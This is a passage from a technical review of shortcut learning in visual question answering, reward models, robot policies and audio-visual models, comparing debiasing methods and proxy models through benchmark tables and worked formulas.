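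This left about 1.12 million rules for about 413,000 training examples. About 50,000 rules use only words and 77,000 use only objects, while about a million (90%) combine the two. One object-only rule is to answer "yes" when the image contains a frisbee, a tree, a hand and a cap.

The counterexamples are the 63,298 validation questions where at least one rule applies and all the rules that apply give the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions are "easy", meaning at least one rule gives the right answer.

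UpDn, a widely used model that represents an image as a set of detected objects, got 63.5% of all questions right but only 33.9% of the counterexamples. This gap is partly because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions and more that start with "what", "where" or "why", which are harder to guess. Some rules give clearer evidence of shortcuts. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on about four. UpDn answered "skateboarding" all 31 times, while the question-only model never did and mostly answered "baseball".

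Dancette and colleagues then retrained UpDn on VQA v2 with seven methods for reducing shortcuts. They used RUBi, LMH and two extensions of LMH. One extension adds a regulariser called RMFE, and the other, CSS, adds synthetic counterfactual examples to the training data. ESR, from Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), keeps the model from fitting its training answers too closely. RandImg, from Teney, Kafle and colleagues' *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), pairs questions with random images and penalises the model for still answering correctly. The last, LfF, is a general method that doesn't target text in particular.

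The table shows the change in accuracy relative to ordinary UpDn, in percentage points. Models in the first column were trained and tested on VQA-CP v2, and those in the other columns on VQA v2.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | Counterexamples | Easy questions | All of VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.64 |
| ESR | +8.76 | −0.65 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| LMH | +12.31 | +0.35 | −3.57 | −2.37 |
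| LMH+RMFE | +14.81 | −0.77 | −3.37 | −2.56 |
| RandImg | +15.63 | +0.50 | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| LMH+CSS | +19.21 | +0.45 | −14.61 | −9.97 |
| LfF | −0.25 | +0.36 | −0.09 | +0.05 |

The six methods aimed at text shortcuts gained between 4 and 19 points on VQA-CP v2, and none gained more than half a point on the counterexamples. LMH+CSS did best on VQA-CP v2, but on VQA v2 it lost almost 10 points overall and gained 0.45 points on the counterexamples.

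Some of these small gains are also unreliable. When Dancette and colleagues repeated the test with object labels from people instead of a detector, the effect of LMH+CSS on the counterexamples changed from +0.45 to −0.50 points. RandImg's effect changed from +0.50 to −0.62 points when the test used the older VQA v1 dataset. Only LMH and LfF gained in all three versions of the test. LMH gained 0.05 to 1.09 points but lost 3.6 to 5.2 points on the easy questions. LfF gained at most 0.41 points.

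### Nine kinds of cue

VQA-CE mixes all its rules together, so its results could hide that a method helps with one kind of shortcut and makes another worse. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), which has a separate o.o.d. test set for each of nine cues. Four are textual: the question type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, and the question type with a keyword. Two are visual: a key object and a pair of key objects. The other three combine a key object with the question type, a keyword, or both.

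To choose the keyword for a question, they measured how much more often each word $w$ occurs with the correct answer $a$ than it would by chance:

$$\mathrm{MI}(w,a) = \log\frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}$$

Here $f$ counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and $K$ is the total number of examples. The keyword is the word with the highest value, and the key object is chosen with the same formula.

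Si and colleagues then grouped the test questions that share a cue and looked for groups dominated by a few answers. They counted a group as imbalanced if the entropy of its answers was below 0.9 times the maximum for that number of answers. Within an imbalanced group, they counted an answer as rare if it had fewer than 1.2 times the average number of examples per answer. The questions with rare answers form the o.o.d. test set.

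For example, suppose the keyword "banana" has 100 test questions, of which 70 have the answer "yellow", 20 "green" and 10 "brown". The normalised entropy is 0.73, so the group is imbalanced. The average is 33 questions per answer, which puts the threshold at 40, so the 30 questions with the answers "green" and "brown" go into the test set.

Unlike VQA-CP v2, VQA-VS leaves the training data unchanged. It also has an in-distribution test set, so researchers can compare the same trained model's performance on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

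The next table shows ordinary UpDn's accuracy and how much three methods change it. In LMH, the bias-only model uses the question type, as before. In LMH-L, a variant by Si and colleagues, it uses the whole question, which brings it closer to the text-only branch of Li and colleagues. SSL pairs questions with the wrong images to balance the training data. The last column shows LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large set of images and text and uses no method against shortcuts.

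| Cue used to build the test set | UpDn | LMH | LMH-L | SSL | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43 | +0.93 | −1.01 | −1.02 | +4.03 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | −1.13 | +0.13 | −1.13 | +6.85 |
| Keyword pair | 56.06 | −1.30 | +0.51 | −1.32 | +8.11 |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29 | −2.06 | +0.81 | −1.48 | +7.93 |
| Object | 33.39 | +0.33 | −1.20 | −0.94 | +4.30 |
| Object pair | 41.31 | +0.08 | −1.35 | −0.90 | +5.09 |
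| Question type and object | 46.45 | −0.30 | −1.08 | −0.92 | +7.09 |
| Keyword and object | 54.29 | −3.15 | +0.10 | −1.40 | +8.17 |
| Question type, keyword and object | 56.92 | −1.95 | +0.45 | −1.50 | +10.52 |
| Average of the nine | 46.80 | −0.95 | −0.29 | −1.18 | +6.90 |
| In-distribution | 65.20 | −8.31 | −1.19 | −0.39 | +7.01 |

LMH lowers the average to 45.85%, LMH-L to 46.51% and SSL to 45.62%. Another variant, which uses an image-only model, does not improve results on any of the nine sets.

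LMH-L shows the best case for partial transfer. It improved accuracy on all five test sets whose cue includes a keyword, but the gains were only 0.10 and 0.45 points on the two that combine the keyword with an object. A model that relies less on the keyword should also rely less on these combinations, because a multimodal shortcut needs both of its parts. LMH-L lost accuracy on both visual sets and on the set that combines an object with the question type.

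LMH's small gain on the object set (0.33 points) may not reflect transfer to a visual shortcut, because the test sets overlap. About 49% of the questions in the object set are also in the question-type set, where LMH gained 0.93 points. If it gained the same on the shared questions, they alone would add about 0.46 points to the object set score, more than the whole gain.

LXMERT improved on UpDn in all nine sets and averaged 53.70%. Si and colleagues take this as evidence that better representations of images and text help to overcome shortcuts. However, LXMERT's in-distribution accuracy rose by almost the same amount, so the gap between in-distribution accuracy and the o.o.d. average was 18.5 points, compared with 18.4 for UpDn. Pretraining seems to have made the model better at answering questions in general without making it less dependent on these shortcuts. Similarly, on VQA-CE, the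 pretrained model ViLBERT scored 5.3 points higher than UpDn on the counterexamples and 3.8 points higher on the easy questions, which only slightly narrowed the 43-point gap between the two kinds of question.

The gap alone is a poor measure, though. LMH reduced it from 18.4 points to 11.0 only because its in-distribution accuracy fell so much.

### Why the gains on VQA-CP v2 disappear

The methods mostly failed on text shortcuts too, so their results are weak evidence on whether removing text shortcuts helps with other kinds. The question-type set in VQA-VS tests nearly the same cue as VQA-CP v2. In experiments by Si and colleagues, LMH gained 10.4 points on VQA-CP v2 but 0.9 on the question-type set. SSL gained 16.0 points on VQA-CP v2 and lost 1.0 on the question-type set. RUBi, which they applied to a different base model, gained 10.9 and lost 5.5. The counterexamples in VQA-CE also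 include questions on which text-only rules fail, so a method that removed only text shortcuts should have made some progress there.

The way VQA-CP v2 was built explains much of this. For each question type, answers that are common in the training set are rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a model can do well by avoiding the common training answers. This works best for yes/no questions, where ruling out one answer leaves only the other.

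Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and most of the question. It identifies the question type and draws an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training over common ones. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions on VQA-CP v2 right, compared with 72.6% for LMH and 68.7% for RUBi. It got almost no questions right when the answer wasn't yes, no or a number.

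The gains don't require better use of the image either. Two other methods, HINT and SCR, train models to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues replaced those regions with random ones, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2 still improved, even when they picked new random regions in every round of training.

If the gains come from avoiding common answers, pushing a model harder to avoid them should raise accuracy on VQA-CP v2 and lower it elsewhere. Si and colleagues found this with LPF, a method with a setting that controls how strongly it limits learning from frequent examples. Raising the setting from 1 to 5 increased accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.1% to 55.7%, but lowered the average over the nine VQA-VS sets from 45.0% to 43.3%. UpDn without LPF averaged 46.8% on the same nine sets.

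The usual check for side effects understated the damage to in-distribution accuracy. Researchers would train one copy of a model on VQA-CP v2 and a second on VQA v2, then report the second copy's score as in-distribution accuracy. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so its common answers are less dominant and these methods have less effect on a model trained on it. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 training questions from VQA-CP v2, so they could test the same copy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. With the strongest version of RandImg, in-distribution accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2% on this test, compared with a drop from 59.9% to 57.2% on the usual check.

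This makes the VQA-CE results harder to interpret. VQA-CE also trained its models on VQA v2, where methods that work by countering common answers have less to correct, so a small effect on the counterexamples would be expected. The small effect still counts against the methods, because a question-only model gets 44% on VQA v2, which leaves plenty of text cues to remove.

### Choosing models on the test set

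VQA-CP v2 has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Clark and colleagues acknowledged doing this for the entropy term and called it an important caveat. Trying more settings makes it more likely that the best one suits that particular test. This risk is greater with out-of-distribution data, because the settings that suit the test can differ a lot from those that suit the training data. In a real application, out-of-distribution examples aren't available in advance for tuning.

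Si and colleagues measured the effect by comparing three ways of choosing when to stop training UpDn, with and without SSL. The figures are averages over the nine VQA-VS test sets.

| Data used to choose the model | UpDn | UpDn with SSL | Effect of SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| O.o.d. test set | 47.08 | 47.32 | +0.24 |
| O.o.d. validation set | 46.96 | 47.22 | +0.26 |
| In-distribution validation set | 46.80 | 45.62 | −1.18 |

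SSL appears to help only when researchers select models on out-of-distribution data. Selecting on a separate out-of-distribution validation set is as misleading as selecting on the test set, because the validation set still reveals how the answers shift.

The effect here is about 1.4 points, far less than SSL's 16-point gain on VQA-CP v2. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since choosing the model with the best score on a reversed test set favours the one that reverses its answers most. Teney and colleagues found that tuning and early stopping had a very large influence on yes/no and number questions, where reversing answers raises scores most. RandImg's results suggest that some real improvement is possible. With a moderate penalty, it raised accuracy on the remaining questions from 44.0% to 46.0%, but still lost 5.5 points in-distribution.

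The first objection applies less to Li and colleagues' results on text-only shortcuts. Their out-of-distribution tests use preference datasets from different sources, and none was built to reverse the preferences in another. VQA-CE and VQA-VS therefore give little reason to doubt that Li and colleagues' reweighting helps against text shortcuts.

### What a text-only model cannot separate

A more basic reason to expect poor transfer to multimodal shortcuts is that a text-only model can show where the text is not enough, but it can't distinguish a good use of the image from a bad one.

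The skateboard rule illustrates this. It correctly answers about 27 of the 31 questions it applies to. The question-only model never answers "skateboarding", so a text-only proxy fails on every question that the shortcut solves. If the training data look similar, giving more weight to the examples the proxy gets wrong will emphasise those that teach the shortcut.

SFC could even make this worse. Suppose that the text-only loss is 2 on every example, and that the main model already follows the skateboard rule. Its loss might then be 0.1 where the rule works and 3 where it fails. These numbers are invented, but they give

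$$\mathrm{SFC}_{\text{rule works}} = \frac{2}{0.1+2} \approx 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{SFC}_{\text{rule fails}} = \frac{2}{3+2} = 0.40$$

In standard training, an example where the rule fails produces a gradient about ten times as large as an example where it works. With SFC, the gradient is only about four times as large. These conflict examples could correct the shortcut, but the main model does badly on them too, so the coefficient reduces their influence, as it did for the mislabelled pair in the previous section.

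None of the benchmark tests included SFC, so this is still a prediction. LMH-L's gains on two multimodal test sets suggest that a text-only model can still help a little when the text alone contains part of the shortcut.

### Newer models

These benchmark results come from models introduced between about 2016 and 2019, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Most of them receive an image only as a set of objects found by a separate detector. Current multimodal language models generate free-form answers and have been trained on far more images and text, so they may depend less on the exact rules that VQA-CE lists. But the SpurLens results on multimodal language models show that greater ability doesn't remove visual shortcuts.

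Both teams also applied the methods only to base models without large-scale pretraining on images and text. They included ViLBERT and LXMERT in the comparisons unmodified, so the results don't show what LMH or RUBi would do for a pretrained model. Li and colleagues started from a pretrained model, but all their tests concerned text.

VQA-CE would be fairly easy to reuse because it requires only its list of counterexamples and a model trained on VQA v2. One could fine-tune a current model on VQA v2 with and without SFC, choose the settings on in-distribution data, and compare the two versions on the counterexamples and the easy questions. One would also need to check the model's earlier training, because VQA v2 and its photographs have been public for years and a current model may already have seen the answers.

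## Can an image-only or background-only model take the place of the text-only one?

If a text-only proxy can't distinguish good uses of the image from bad ones, the obvious remedy is to use a different proxy. Li and colleagues propose an image-only or background-only branch with the same weighting rule, but they tested neither.

In their own setting, an image-only proxy would not work. They don't discuss the reason, but it follows from their formulas.

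### The image cancels out

An image-only branch gives a score $r_v(v)$ that depends only on the image. Both responses in a preference pair belong to the same image, so they get the same score, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P = \sigma\big(r_v(v) - r_v(v)\big) = \sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad L_v = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

This is true of every pair, whatever the branch's parameters are, so changing them can't lower the loss. The gradient is therefore zero and the branch learns nothing. Adding the query doesn't help, because both responses share that too.

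With this constant in place of the text-only loss, the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC) becomes

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \frac{\ln 2}{L + \ln 2}$$

where $L$ is still the main branch's loss. The table shows the effect on a pair's gradient, which determines its influence on training.

| Main branch's loss (probability of the right preference) | SFC | Gradient, standard | Gradient, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
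| 0.10 (90%) | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.69 (50%) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.00 (14%) | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 5.00 (0.7%) | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The weight is highest for pairs the main branch has already learned. In standard training, a pair with a loss of 2 has about nine times as much influence as one with a loss of 0.1, but here it has less than three times as much. If the main branch had learned a visual shortcut, the conflict examples would have high losses, so they would get the lowest weights.

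Because the software treats SFC as a fixed number, this amounts to ordinary training with a different loss, $\ln 2 \cdot \ln(1 + L/\ln 2)$. The image-only branch contributes only a constant to that expression. A loss that grows this slowly can help when many labels are wrong, so an experiment might show a small improvement unrelated to visual shortcuts.

The cancellation also limits the harm a purely visual shortcut can do. If a reward model gives higher scores to anything said about a sunny photograph, both responses gain equally and their order stays the same. The same is true in Best-of-N selection, where all the candidates describe one image. A visual cue can change which response wins only if it affects the responses' scores differently. For example, grass in the background might raise the score of "a cow" above that of "a goat".

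### Adding the responses brings back the text

A background-only branch would therefore also need the responses. It could learn that "a cow" tends to be the preferred response when there is grass, but it could also learn everything the text-only branch learned, such as to prefer longer responses or ones without irrelevant details.

The failures of a branch given both the text and the background would be hard to interpret. A text-only model got 99.5% of the POVID test pairs right, so this branch could do equally well by ignoring the background. The weights would then be much the same as those from the text-only branch, and any improvement might come entirely from reducing text shortcuts.

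One could try to isolate the background by training both branches and looking for pairs on which the background makes predictions worse than the text alone does. This would require a third model during training and a new weighting rule, so it is a larger change than replacing one proxy with another.

### Tasks in which the image alone is informative

The cancellation occurs only in preference pairs whose two responses share an image. In classification, the label is a property of the image, so a background-only model can learn that grass usually goes with the label "cow". In visual question answering, an image-only model can learn which answers tend to go with which images, and its loss varies between examples.

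Image-only cues also seem to be common in current question-answering data. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan et al., 2025) measured how much multimodal language models rely on the image, the question and their interaction across 23 benchmarks. It found that many benchmarks intended to reduce text-only biases had increased dependence on the image alone. Some of that dependence could be legitimate, but it means an image-only proxy has cues to learn.

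An image-only model also suits preferences between two images. Reward models for image generators usually learn from pairs of images made from the same prompt, so the loss of a text-only branch stays at $\ln 2$, while an image-only model can be quite informative. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) trains an image-only model to predict human preferences, as part of a method that improves scoring accuracy by over 10%.

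Such reward models appear to have visual shortcuts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an image generator trained to maximise the score of HPSv3, a widely used reward model. When prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and the image still got a high score. An image-only proxy with Li and colleagues' weighting might help by emphasising pairs in which the less attractive image won because it matched the prompt. However, people also want images to be attractive, so the proxy would capture some legitimate evidence too.

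Another option is to change the pairs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds pairs in which the image is the same and only the prompt differs. A model can't judge these pairs from the image alone, so it has to check the image against the prompt. The resulting reward model improved results on a benchmark of complex prompts by an average of 4.0% when used to select images and 5.5% when used to train a generator.

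*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training pairs for question-answering models that keep the question and response fixed and vary the image. Such pairs can't be solved from the text alone, so including them in preference data for multimodal models could partly replace a separately trained proxy.

### An image-only proxy in visual question answering

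Si and colleagues came closest to testing the proposal in their VQA-VS experiments, which included LMH-V, the image-only variant of LMH. They trained a model with the main model's architecture on images without questions, then used its predictions as the bias-only part of LMH. Accuracy fell slightly even on the two test sets that concern visual cues.

| Test set | UpDn | UpDn with LMH-V |
|---|---|---|
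| Object | 33.39 | 33.12 |
| Object pair | 41.31 | 40.74 |
| Average of the nine | 46.80 | 46.38 |
| In-distribution | 65.20 | 64.67 |

Si and colleagues think the proxy captured the wrong visual cues. It learned from visual features directly, while the test sets are based on annotated object types. Each image had 36 feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, and the annotations distinguish only 81 kinds of object, so the two could easily support different shortcuts. Si and colleagues conclude that such methods depend on designing the biased feature carefully. A proxy that received only the list of annotated objects would test their explanation, but they did not train one.

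Another possible reason is that the image-only model was too weak to have much effect. People can ask many different questions about one picture, and a model that doesn't receive the question has to spread its guesses over all their answers. LMH-V changed accuracy by less than a point on every test in the comparison, whereas ordinary LMH reduced in-distribution accuracy by 8.3 points. This suggests the image-only predictions altered training only slightly.

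LMH-V combines predictions instead of reweighting examples as SFC does, so its failure doesn't show that SFC would fail with the same proxy. But SFC also depends on how informative the proxy's errors are. If an image-only model got most answers wrong, SFC would give a high weight to nearly every question.

### What a proxy needs to capture and what it needs to miss

A useful proxy must capture the spurious cue, miss the intended evidence, and fail on enough training examples. An image-only branch in a single-image reward model captures nothing. A branch given the responses and the background captures too much. LMH-V may have captured cues other than those tested.

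Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, formalise these requirements and test them on images. They train the proxy on a damaged version of each input, $T(x)$, which should keep the spurious cue $z$ but lose the intended evidence. They then weight each example by

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid T(x))}$$

which is how common the label $y$ is overall, divided by the probability that the proxy gives it. In the invented cow and camel data from the first section, a background proxy gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when the animal is on its usual background and 0.1 when it isn't. Half the images show each animal, so the weights are 0.56 and 5. The 450 cows on grass then count as 250 images, and so do the 50 cows on sand, which means that the background no longer predicts the animal.

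They tested this on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the spurious cue was the hospital. In training, 90% of the images with enlarged hearts came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy ones came from another. The test sets for the X-ray task and for the first Waterbirds column below reversed the training correlation.

That column and the X-ray column use the weights above. The worst-group column uses Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives a fixed extra weight to the examples that a first model misclassifies.

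| What the proxy received | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group (JTT) | Chest X-rays, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy (standard training) | 68.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| The true background or hospital | 87.2 | – | 81.7 |
| The whole image | – | 86.5 | – |
| Only the edge of the image | 86.9 | 88.2 | 78.7 |
| The image in shuffled patches | 86.9 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| The image without low frequencies | 83.5 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
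| The image without its brightest pixels | 86.9 | 87.0 | 71.0 |
| A random crop | 73.7 | 75.0 | 59.9 |
| The image with added noise | 82.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 |

The edge-only proxy is close to the background-only model that Li and colleagues propose. Its input was a 14-pixel-wide frame around a blacked-out square. The frame covered less than a quarter of the image, but the proxy did almost as well on Waterbirds as the true background labels. Shuffling also works, because cutting the image into small squares and rearranging them destroys the bird's shape, which extends over many squares, but keeps the colour and texture of the water.

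Random crops leave the proxy with too much of the intended evidence. They often contain the bird or the heart, so the proxy's errors are less informative about the background. On the X-rays, the result was worse with this proxy (59.9%) than with no proxy (65.3%).

A proxy can also miss the spurious cue, as in one of their text experiments. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the shortcuts depended on the words the two sentences share. They used a method that, like SFC, weights examples by a proxy's failures. Accuracy was 63.6% with standard training and 69.3% with a proxy given the known cues. A proxy given both sentences in scrambled order reached 68.4%, but one given only the second sentence reached 65.2%, because it couldn't detect which words the sentences share. An image-only or text-only proxy would have the same problem with the racket rule, which needs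 a cue from each modality.

These results are encouraging for background proxies, but they required knowledge of the task, namely that the heart is in the middle of an X-ray and that shape identifies a bird. Puli and colleagues also used group labels on the validation images to choose the settings for JTT.

### How visual proxies depend on the task

Recent work on visual cues gives the proxy an input without whatever the task is supposed to measure. In action recognition, where a model identifies what someone is doing in a video, the input lacks motion. *ALBAR* (2025) repeats a single frame to make a motionless clip and trains the model to do badly on it. A still frame can also contain legitimate evidence about the action, such as a person's posture, so this training may remove more than the shortcut.

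For image classification, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) removes the object from an image and compares a small classifier's confidence in the correct class before and after. Masking every image at each training step was too slow, so the method trains another model to estimate the result. It uses these estimates to adjust the backgrounds of training images instead of weighting the examples.

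*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) is closer to reweighting. It estimates how strongly each image shows an unwanted concept, such as a beach background, then weights the images so that the concept no longer predicts the label. A waterbird on grass would get a higher weight than one on a beach. This works with backgrounds that vary continuously, so nobody has to sort them into groups.

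Audio-visual question answering is harder because the intended evidence changes with the question. *Look, Listen, and Answer* (2024) trains separate question-only, audio-only and video-only models, and pushes the main model's output away from each of their outputs. *FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (2025) uses the same strategy. This makes sense for a question that requires both sound and video. But if the question is how many people are on stage, the video-only model has all the intended evidence apart from the question itself, and pushing the main model away from its output could penalise a correct answer.

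Removing the background from the main model's input avoids the need for a proxy, but it can reduce accuracy. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) did this in action recognition by keeping only the people in each video. The model's background bias fell, but so did its accuracy on datasets where the background and the action are strongly correlated, because some of the background was useful context. Reweighting leaves the background available, which is an advantage if it is sometimes real evidence.

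### SFC with a good background proxy

SFC would not be equivalent to the weights used by Puli and colleagues even if the proxy predicted perfectly from the background. Their weights depend only on the proxy and the label, while SFC also depends on the main model.

In the cow and camel data, the background proxy's loss is 0.11 on the usual backgrounds and 2.30 on the unusual ones. If the main model relies on the background in the same way, it has the same losses and SFC is 0.5 for every image, so the 450 cows on grass still outweigh the 50 cows on sand by nine to one.

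If the main model has instead already learned to recognise the animal and has a loss of 0.1 on every image, SFC is about 0.51 on the usual backgrounds and 0.96 on the unusual ones, which reduces the ratio to about five to one. SFC therefore corrects the imbalance most after the main model has begun to use the right evidence.

The same argument applies to text, where the reweighting still helped, so it doesn't prove that SFC would fail on backgrounds. In practice, the two branches might learn at different speeds, which would change the weights. Running SFC on Waterbirds with an edge-only proxy would be an easy way to test this, and comparing the results with those from the weights used by Puli and colleagues would show whether including the main model's loss helps.

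### When the proxy hardly ever fails

A proxy can meet the other requirements and still be of little use if the spurious cue is almost always right. Puli and colleagues give a bound that shows why. Let $p_\perp$ be the ideal training distribution, in which the label and the cue are independent, and $p_T$ the distribution that the proxy's weights produce. Then

$$\lVert p_\perp - p_T \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon$$

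Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the proxy's predictions are from those of a model given the true cue, and $m$ is large when the proxy gives some correct labels a very low probability. For a perfect background proxy in the cow and camel data, $m$ is about 7. If 99% of the animals were on their usual backgrounds instead of 90%, $m$ would be about 71, so the same small error in the proxy could do ten times as much damage. Only 10 of the 1,000 images would be conflict examples, and each would count as 50 images.

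This situation is common in data for training robots. A vision-language-action model receives a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements. People often collect the training data by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the image almost always means that the instruction is to open it. *APT* (2026) derives a bound on how much worse a policy without the instruction can do:

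$$L_{\text{full}} \le L_{\text{image}} \le L_{\text{full}} + H(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image})$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If it is close to zero, the image-only policy has almost the same loss as the full policy, and an image-only proxy has few failures from which to compute weights.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without instructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In three of LIBERO's four parts, each scene goes with one task, and policies succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts without instructions and 92.0% to 98.8% with them. In the fourth part, the same scene allows several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. An image-only proxy would therefore have many useful failures in the fourth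 part but few in the other three.

Lian and colleagues also trained policies with an image-only branch, the clearest recent success for such a design. The average success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training data, and from 59.2% to 80.8% in tests with a real robot arm and four kinds of vegetable.

Their method doesn't reweight examples. It adds a term to the loss that is meant to reward actions for carrying information about the instruction that the image doesn't provide:

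$$\log p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image}, \text{action features}) - \log p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image})$$

The action features in this term come from the image-only branch, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The software also treats the term's second part as a constant. In effect, the term trains the model to predict the instruction from the image, which may help mainly by preserving the model's ability to process language. During training, the standard policy lost its ability to hold a coherent conversation, while the new one kept it. The gains are therefore good evidence that the whole method works, but weaker evidence that the image-only branch corrected a visual shortcut by exposing its failures.

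Lian and colleagues recommend that future datasets include more scenes in which several instructions are possible. Such data would discourage the shortcut directly and give an image-only proxy more failures to learn from.

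## What can be done when the right answer comes from the wrong modality?

On much of the robot data, an image-only proxy rarely fails. It may never fail on questions about the sound in recordings of musicians, because the picture nearly always shows which instrument is playing.

### Why reweighting needs conflict examples

Suppose the picture and the sound agree in every training example. One possible rule is to name the instrument in the picture, and another is to name the instrument in the sound. Both rules give the same answer to every example, so they have the same loss on each example $n$, and for any weights $w_n$

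$$\sum_n w_n\,\ell_n^{\text{picture}} = \sum_n w_n\,\ell_n^{\text{sound}}$$

Nothing in the data separates the two rules, so no choice of weights can steer training towards the one that uses sound. This holds for the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, the weights that Puli and colleagues use, and filtering. A better proxy wouldn't help for the same reason.

In some real recordings, the picture is blurred or hides the instrument, and giving these examples more weight would make the sound more useful. But a model can fit them by using the sound only when the picture is unclear, and still answer "cello" whenever a cello is visible.

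A few recordings may contain a real conflict between audio and video, such as an instrument playing off-screen. If there were 5 of these among 10,000, each would need about 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary recording to balance the rest. A proxy would also flag mislabelled recordings as conflict examples, so they would get the same weight. Making conflict examples is more practical, as Ma and Lin did in a September 2026 preprint.

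### Swapping pictures and sounds

Ma and Lin start with two recordings that share a question but have different answers. For example, the answer to "Is there a cello sound?" might be yes for the first recording (which they call "own") and no for the second (the "partner"). They pair each recording's image with each recording's sound, which gives four cells. Two cells are the original recordings and the other two are conflict examples.

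In each cell, they measure how strongly the model prefers the own recording's answer to the partner's:

$$m_{uv} = \log p(\text{own answer} \mid \text{image } u, \text{sound } v) - \log p(\text{partner's answer} \mid \text{image } u, \text{sound } v)$$

The first subscript gives the source of the image and the second the source of the sound, with $o$ for own and $x$ for partner. A margin of 2 means the model assigns the own answer about seven times the probability of the partner's, and a negative margin means the partner's answer gets the higher probability. The model outputs these probabilities without writing any reasoning first.

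The effect of the sound is the average change in the margin when one swaps the sound and keeps the image. The effect of the image is defined in the same way:

$$E_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{oo}-m_{ox})+(m_{xo}-m_{xx})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{oo}-m_{xo})+(m_{ox}-m_{xx})\big]$$

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{|E_{\text{image}}|}{|E_{\text{sound}}|+|E_{\text{image}}|}$$

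The index should be 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the image. It is 0.5 if the image matters as much as the sound.

Here are invented margins for two models that answer the cello question.

| Image | Sound | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Own | Partner | No | 0 | −1 |
| Partner | Own | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Partner | Partner | No | −2 | −2 |

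For model A, the image and the sound each have an effect of ½(2 + 2) = 2, so the index is 0.5 and neither outweighs the other when they disagree. For model B, the sound has an effect of ½(3 + 3) = 3 and the image has an effect of ½(1 + 1) = 1, so the index is 0.25.

Model B gives the correct answer in all four cells, so an accuracy test would not detect a problem, even on the swapped recordings. But the picture still changes how strongly the model favours the correct answer, and if the cello were fainter, the picture could determine which answer it gives.

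Ma and Lin applied this test to MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of questions about musical performances. On questions about sound, the index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, two openly available omni-modal models. It was 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further training in reasoning. For all three models, the picture therefore mattered about as much as the sound.

The models' use of image and sound depended partly on the question. When the question was about the picture, the image effect was more than twice the sound effect. As a check, Ma and Lin randomly reassigned recordings to questions 1,000 times, and both effects then centred on zero.

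### Letting the question decide the label

The same four cells can serve as training data. Ma and Lin's method, DMC-Repair (for "designated-modality counterfactuals"), labels each cell with the answer for the recording that supplied the modality the question asks about.

| Image | Sound | "Is there a cello sound?" | "Is there a cello in the video?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | Yes | Yes |
| Own | Partner | No | Yes |
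| Partner | Own | Yes | No |
| Partner | Partner | No | No |

For the question about sound, each image appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so both answers are equally likely given the image. They are also equally likely given whether the image and sound match, because one matched cell has the answer "yes" and the other "no", as do the two mismatched cells. With only the original recordings (the first and last rows), the image would predict the answer perfectly.

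A model can determine the label from the image and whether the sound matches it. But it needs the sound to check for a match, so it is still using the sound indirectly.

The method trains on questions about pictures at the same time. The image that is useless for the first question in the table gives the answer to the second, so a model can't succeed by always ignoring images. It has to work out from the question which modality to use.

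Training compares only the two candidate answers and ignores any reasoning the model might write. For each cell the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-[s(\text{correct answer})-s(\text{other answer})]\big)$$

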